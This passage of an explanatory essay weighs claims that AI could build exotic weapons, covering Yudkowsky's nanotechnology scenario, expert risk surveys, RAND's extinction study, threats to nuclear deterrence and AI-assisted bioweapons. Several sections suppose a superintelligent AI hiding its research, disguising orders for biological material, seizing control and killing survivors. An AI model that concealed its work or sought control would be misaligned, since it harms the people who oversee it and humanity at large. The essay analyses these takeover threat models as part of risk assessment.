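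*AGI Ruin* also uses nanotechnology to illustrate how AI might prevent a catastrophe. Yudkowsky thinks the builders of the first safe AI would have to use that AI for some drastic act that stopped everyone else from building a dangerous one. His usual example is nanomachines that destroy the world's AI chips. He doesn't recommend this, and offers it only as a rough guide to how powerful the AI would have to be. If nanomachines aren't feasible, his argument loses this example as well as its example of an attack.

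### Can anybody refute these stories?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory explains every observation after the event but predicts none. They call a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable". When today's AIs behave well, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that good behaviour says little about an AI's real aims. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

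These critics run Mechanize, a company working to automate jobs with AI, so they have an interest in the outcome, as they more or less admit in their opening line. Their criticism is about AI's motives and the book's fictional story, not weapons. It applies only partly to weapons, because a detailed weapon story contains many testable claims.

Some of those tests have already happened. Yudkowsky recalls critics asking how even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, an early step in his scenario. AlphaFold, which is nothing like a superintelligence, then largely solved the problem. Other tests proved him wrong, such as his 1999 guess that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. Freitas's calculations of how fast a machine could gather carbon from the air are also testable.

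If a critic finds a step that wouldn't work, a defender can reply that a superintelligence would find another way. That may be true, but the reply turns the diamondoid bacteria from a lower bound into a stand-in for some unknown method, and no further chemistry can count against the scenario.

The best reply to the charge is that a claim can be hard to test and still be true. The opposite prediction, that superintelligence will turn out fine, is equally hard to test, because both sides expect today's weaker AIs to leave humanity alive. Humanity's survival so far therefore favours neither side. People have to compare which assumptions each side needs, how well each assumption fits what is known, and where the reasoning might break. A commenter, S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, adds that no current AI could survive without people, so even a hostile one would gain nothing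 by attacking yet.

This reply works against anyone who dismisses the danger because nobody can test it, but it is a much weaker defence of near-certainty. If the good behaviour of current AIs is weak evidence of safety, most of the confidence in a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* must come from theory, and theories tested so little are often wrong. Barnett and colleagues go too far in the other direction when they say that the most plausible risks are those with direct precedents in existing AI, because a physicist applying the same standard in 1933 would have ignored the atomic bomb.

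### Many unlikely weapons

Even if each weapon is unlikely, the chance of at least one of them may not be low. A small calculation illustrates this, using invented numbers rather than estimates of any real risk.

Suppose a weapon works only if all five premises hold (physical possibility, obtainable means, fast research, concealment, and use without adequate defence), and each has a 50 per cent chance of holding. The chance that the weapon works is then 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. With ten such weapons, each working or failing independently of the others, the chance that all ten fail is 0.969¹⁰, or about 73 per cent, which leaves a 27 per cent chance that at least one works.

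Real weapons would not succeed or fail independently. Several may depend on fast research, for instance, which depends mostly on the AI, so they may fail together if AI can't speed up experiments. The more premises the weapons share, the less a longer list raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If all ten share one premise, that chance is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9375¹⁰), or about 24 per cent.

| Premises shared by all ten weapons | Chance that at least one weapon meets all five |
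|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| One | 24% |
| Two | 18% |
| Three | 12% |
| Four | 6% |
| All five | 3% |

The result depends even more on the starting numbers. With ten independent weapons, a 20 per cent chance for each premise gives an overall probability of 0.3 per cent, while an 80 per cent chance gives about 98 per cent. Reasonable people could disagree about the premises by that much, so the calculation can't be used to decide how worried anyone should be.

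Two mistakes are common in these arguments. Sceptics refute a single weapon and think they have answered the whole argument, while believers list many weapons and treat each one as reasonably likely. A californium bullet adds almost nothing to the total probability of catastrophe, and neither would a list of ten such weapons.

Multiplying probabilities can also give a misleading estimate for a single weapon. An AI good enough to finish the research quickly would probably also be good at hiding it, so the chance of concealment should be higher once fast research is assumed. This is why Carlsmith judges each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Without that assumption, the final estimate will usually be too low.

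### What people have estimated

In July 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked people attending a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford how likely various disasters were before 2100. The median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that molecular nanotechnology weapons would cause human extinction and a 25 per cent chance that they would kill at least a million people. The median estimate of extinction was the same for superintelligent AI and lower for engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

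The survey was informal, and its respondents had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes. Few of them could have been experts on all the risks, and none on weapons that did not exist. The 5 per cent figure reflects what an interested group thought in 2008, when nanotechnology was much more prominent in such discussions than it is now.

Later surveys mostly asked about AI and left out the weapon. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. One group was asked how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and gave a median of 5 per cent. Another group was asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, and gave a median of 10 per cent. The second question is narrower, so its answer should have been lower. It was twice as high, which suggests that the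 wording affected the estimates and that many respondents had no settled number in mind.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) argued about these risks for months. The two groups' estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction still differed by a factor of about eight. The superforecasters have a better record on ordinary questions, but they expected AI to improve more slowly than it has.

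| Who answered | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction by nanotechnology weapons before 2100 | 5% |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction by superintelligent AI before 2100 | 5% |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction by an engineered pandemic before 2100 | 2% |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction by nuclear war before 2100 | 1% |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction by a nanotechnology accident before 2100 | 0.5% |
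| Specialists, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares such figures with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who studied the city's death records in 1662. Graunt found that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six. Anyone with the same records could check his calculation, but no such records exist for extinction. The surveys can show which risks people take seriously and how much they disagree, but averaging more guesses doesn't measure the risk itself.

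In 2025, Michael Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They did not estimate any probabilities. They studied nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate damage to the climate, so their scenarios used technology that scientists understand fairly well and left out nanomachines.

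Vermeer explained the results for general readers in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. People are so numerous, adaptable and widely scattered that killing all of them would be extremely hard. Even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave about 800,000 people alive. To cause extinction, an AI would need to have that as its goal, control the necessary machinery, get people to help without understanding why, and keep working after the people who maintained it had died. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that nuclear war and climate change are unlikely to cause extinction and that pandemics are a bigger threat. But the researchers could not rule out extinction.

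The study is useful because it separates killing nearly everyone from killing everyone. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the advocacy group Existential Risk Observatory, argues that the study looks at the problem in the wrong order, because an AI that had already taken control could kill the survivors with simple technology, as governments have done in many genocides, and take as long as it liked. The reply is right about what an AI could do once in control, but that leaves the question of how it would gain control, which is when an exotic weapon would be most useful to it.

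### Wonder weapons and nuclear retaliation

Governments worry more about a rival getting a decisive weapon first than about extinction. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND list "wonder weapons" first. Their main example is a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not strike back. They list separately the problem that people without expertise might use AI to make weapons of mass destruction. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang similarly separate the risk that AI could upset the balance of power between states from the risk that AI hackers and virologists could help rogue actors cause a catastrophe.

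To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, a state would have to stop the rival from retaliating. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks superintelligence could make this possible. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) reports his view that superintelligence would find the enemy's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones.

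The drones are the weaker half of this idea. Somebody would have to deliver them deep inside enemy territory, and no flying drone can reach a submarine hundreds of feet under the sea. Goldstein and Salib are unsure about the other half. Nuclear weapons use old, simple technology and are not connected to networks that an attacker could hack directly, although the systems that send launch orders might be vulnerable. They also warn against assuming that an AI can do anything.

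Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discuss the problem in more detail in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization with a podcast. An attacker could try to destroy every enemy weapon, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles after launch. AI could help with all three, but each has limits that better software doesn't remove.

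Submarines are hard to find because radar barely works through seawater and the ocean is huge and noisy. AI could combine faint signals from many sensors, but somebody would have to put those sensors in the water, some near hostile coasts. Truck-mounted missiles are easier to find, because that largely means recognising patterns in satellite pictures. Even so, the defender can use decoys, tunnels and netting over roads, none of which requires advanced AI. Missile defence has less than 30 minutes to track and hit targets moving at 20 times the speed of sound. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

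The attacker also has to find nearly everything at once. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country has 10 submarines and 60 mobile launchers, and that an AI has a 99 per cent chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, it will find all 70 only about 49 per cent of the time. To have a 99 per cent chance of finding them all, it would need about a 99.99 per cent chance of finding each one. One missed submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

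Strategists disagree about whether a nearly perfect first strike would be enough. Most academics think that even a tenth of Russia's weapons would do so much damage that destroying the other nine tenths would hardly matter. American policy has long given more weight to limiting the damage, since losing two cities is much better than losing twenty. A leader who accepts this second view might be more willing to risk an imperfect first strike.

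Winter-Levy and Lalwani see very fast progress in AI as the biggest uncertainty. Defenders can answer most threats if they have a few years, but perhaps not if the threat appears within months. Rivals would see a country filling the ocean with sensors or building thousands of interceptors, but they might not see it using better AI to analyse intelligence it had already collected. A sudden improvement in software could therefore threaten deterrence more than new hardware.

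Winter-Levy points out that even if missile defence became perfect, a state could still hide portable nuclear devices in its enemy's territory in advance. These could help a weaker country keep its ability to retaliate, and make it harder for a leader in AI to dominate. But this would be a dangerous form of deterrence, since the devices could be stolen or set off by mistake.

A wonder weapon can do harm even if it never works. A country that feared losing its ability to retaliate might build more warheads, let junior officers launch them, or set up a "dead hand" system that fires automatically. Goldstein and Salib discuss such measures and think they would greatly increase the risk of an accidental launch. This danger depends on what governments believe about AI, and poor evidence could convince them, as it convinced some American officials about the hafnium bomb.

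### Why biology comes first

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei discusses how individuals or small groups might misuse AI for mass destruction. Biology worries him by far the most, because an attack could kill so many people and is so hard to defend against.

Amodei argues that, so far, few people have had both the skill to cause a disaster and the wish to do it. Somebody who can work with dangerous viruses has usually spent years in training and has a career to lose, while an angry loner usually lacks the skill. An AI tutor could teach it to him. Amodei accepts that such people may find biological attacks unappealing, since the attacks take patience and the attacker can't control who falls ill. But he doesn't want to rely on that, because a single exception could be enough to cause a disaster.

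The five premises support his ranking. Natural pathogens have killed millions of people many times. Because pathogens copy themselves, an attacker would not need large factories. Biological work needs much less space and rare material than a nuclear programme, so it is easier to hide. As Choussat argues, an attacker mostly lacks expertise, which AI can supply, although practical laboratory skill remains an obstacle.

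The ranking has changed since 2008, when the people surveyed in Oxford thought nanotechnology weapons more likely than engineered pandemics to cause extinction. Biology has advanced greatly since then, while nanotechnology researchers have only begun to place small groups of atoms. Biology's lead is clearest for attacks that kill millions. For extinction, RAND's point about scattered survivors still applies, except perhaps to something like mirror bacteria that could also destroy crops and ecosystems.

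### Precautions when nobody knows the odds

When well-informed people can't agree on the probabilities, or even on a complete list of the dangers, it makes little sense to choose precautions by multiplying guesses. It is safer to start with measures that help against several dangers, cost little, and can be reversed if the fear proves mistaken.

Some precautions protect against more than one threat. For example, companies that make DNA to order can refuse dangerous sequences and check who their customers are. These checks are mainly meant to prevent engineered pandemics, but the AI in *AGI Ruin* also begins by ordering biological material from such companies. The checks might therefore stop a nanotechnology attack at its first step, although a superintelligence could perhaps disguise its order. Guarding fissile material is worthwhile whether the bomb would fill a truck or a backpack. Protecting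 advanced AI models from theft helps against every weapon that depends on their advice.

Lalwani suggests similar "no-regrets" measures for nuclear deterrence, which would be sensible even if AI made no further progress. She says governments should bring AI specialists into nuclear policy, search their command systems for weaknesses that an AI could exploit, and keep talking to their rivals. She also wants officials to be careful about calling AI a race for a "wonder weapon", since such talk can frighten a rival into acting rashly.

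Measures that create serious dangers of their own, such as automatic retaliation or Bostrom's system of constant surveillance, need much stronger evidence. A future government could abuse the surveillance system, which might be very hard to dismantle. People could use a vague fear of unknown weapons to justify almost any such measure, which is a good reason not to accept that fear as sufficient.

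Governments could decide in advance which developments would make them reassess the threat from the more exotic weapons. In nanotechnology, such a development might be a molecular machine that makes its own tools, or a device that builds moving parts from hard materials. In fusion, it might be a trigger that fits on a truck, and for drones, an insect-sized robot that flies several kilometres on its own power. Watching for such milestones costs very little, and most would probably appear in published research or company announcements years before a weapon did. A secret project by a state or an AI might not disclose them, so governments would also have to watch for unusual purchases of equipment and computing power.
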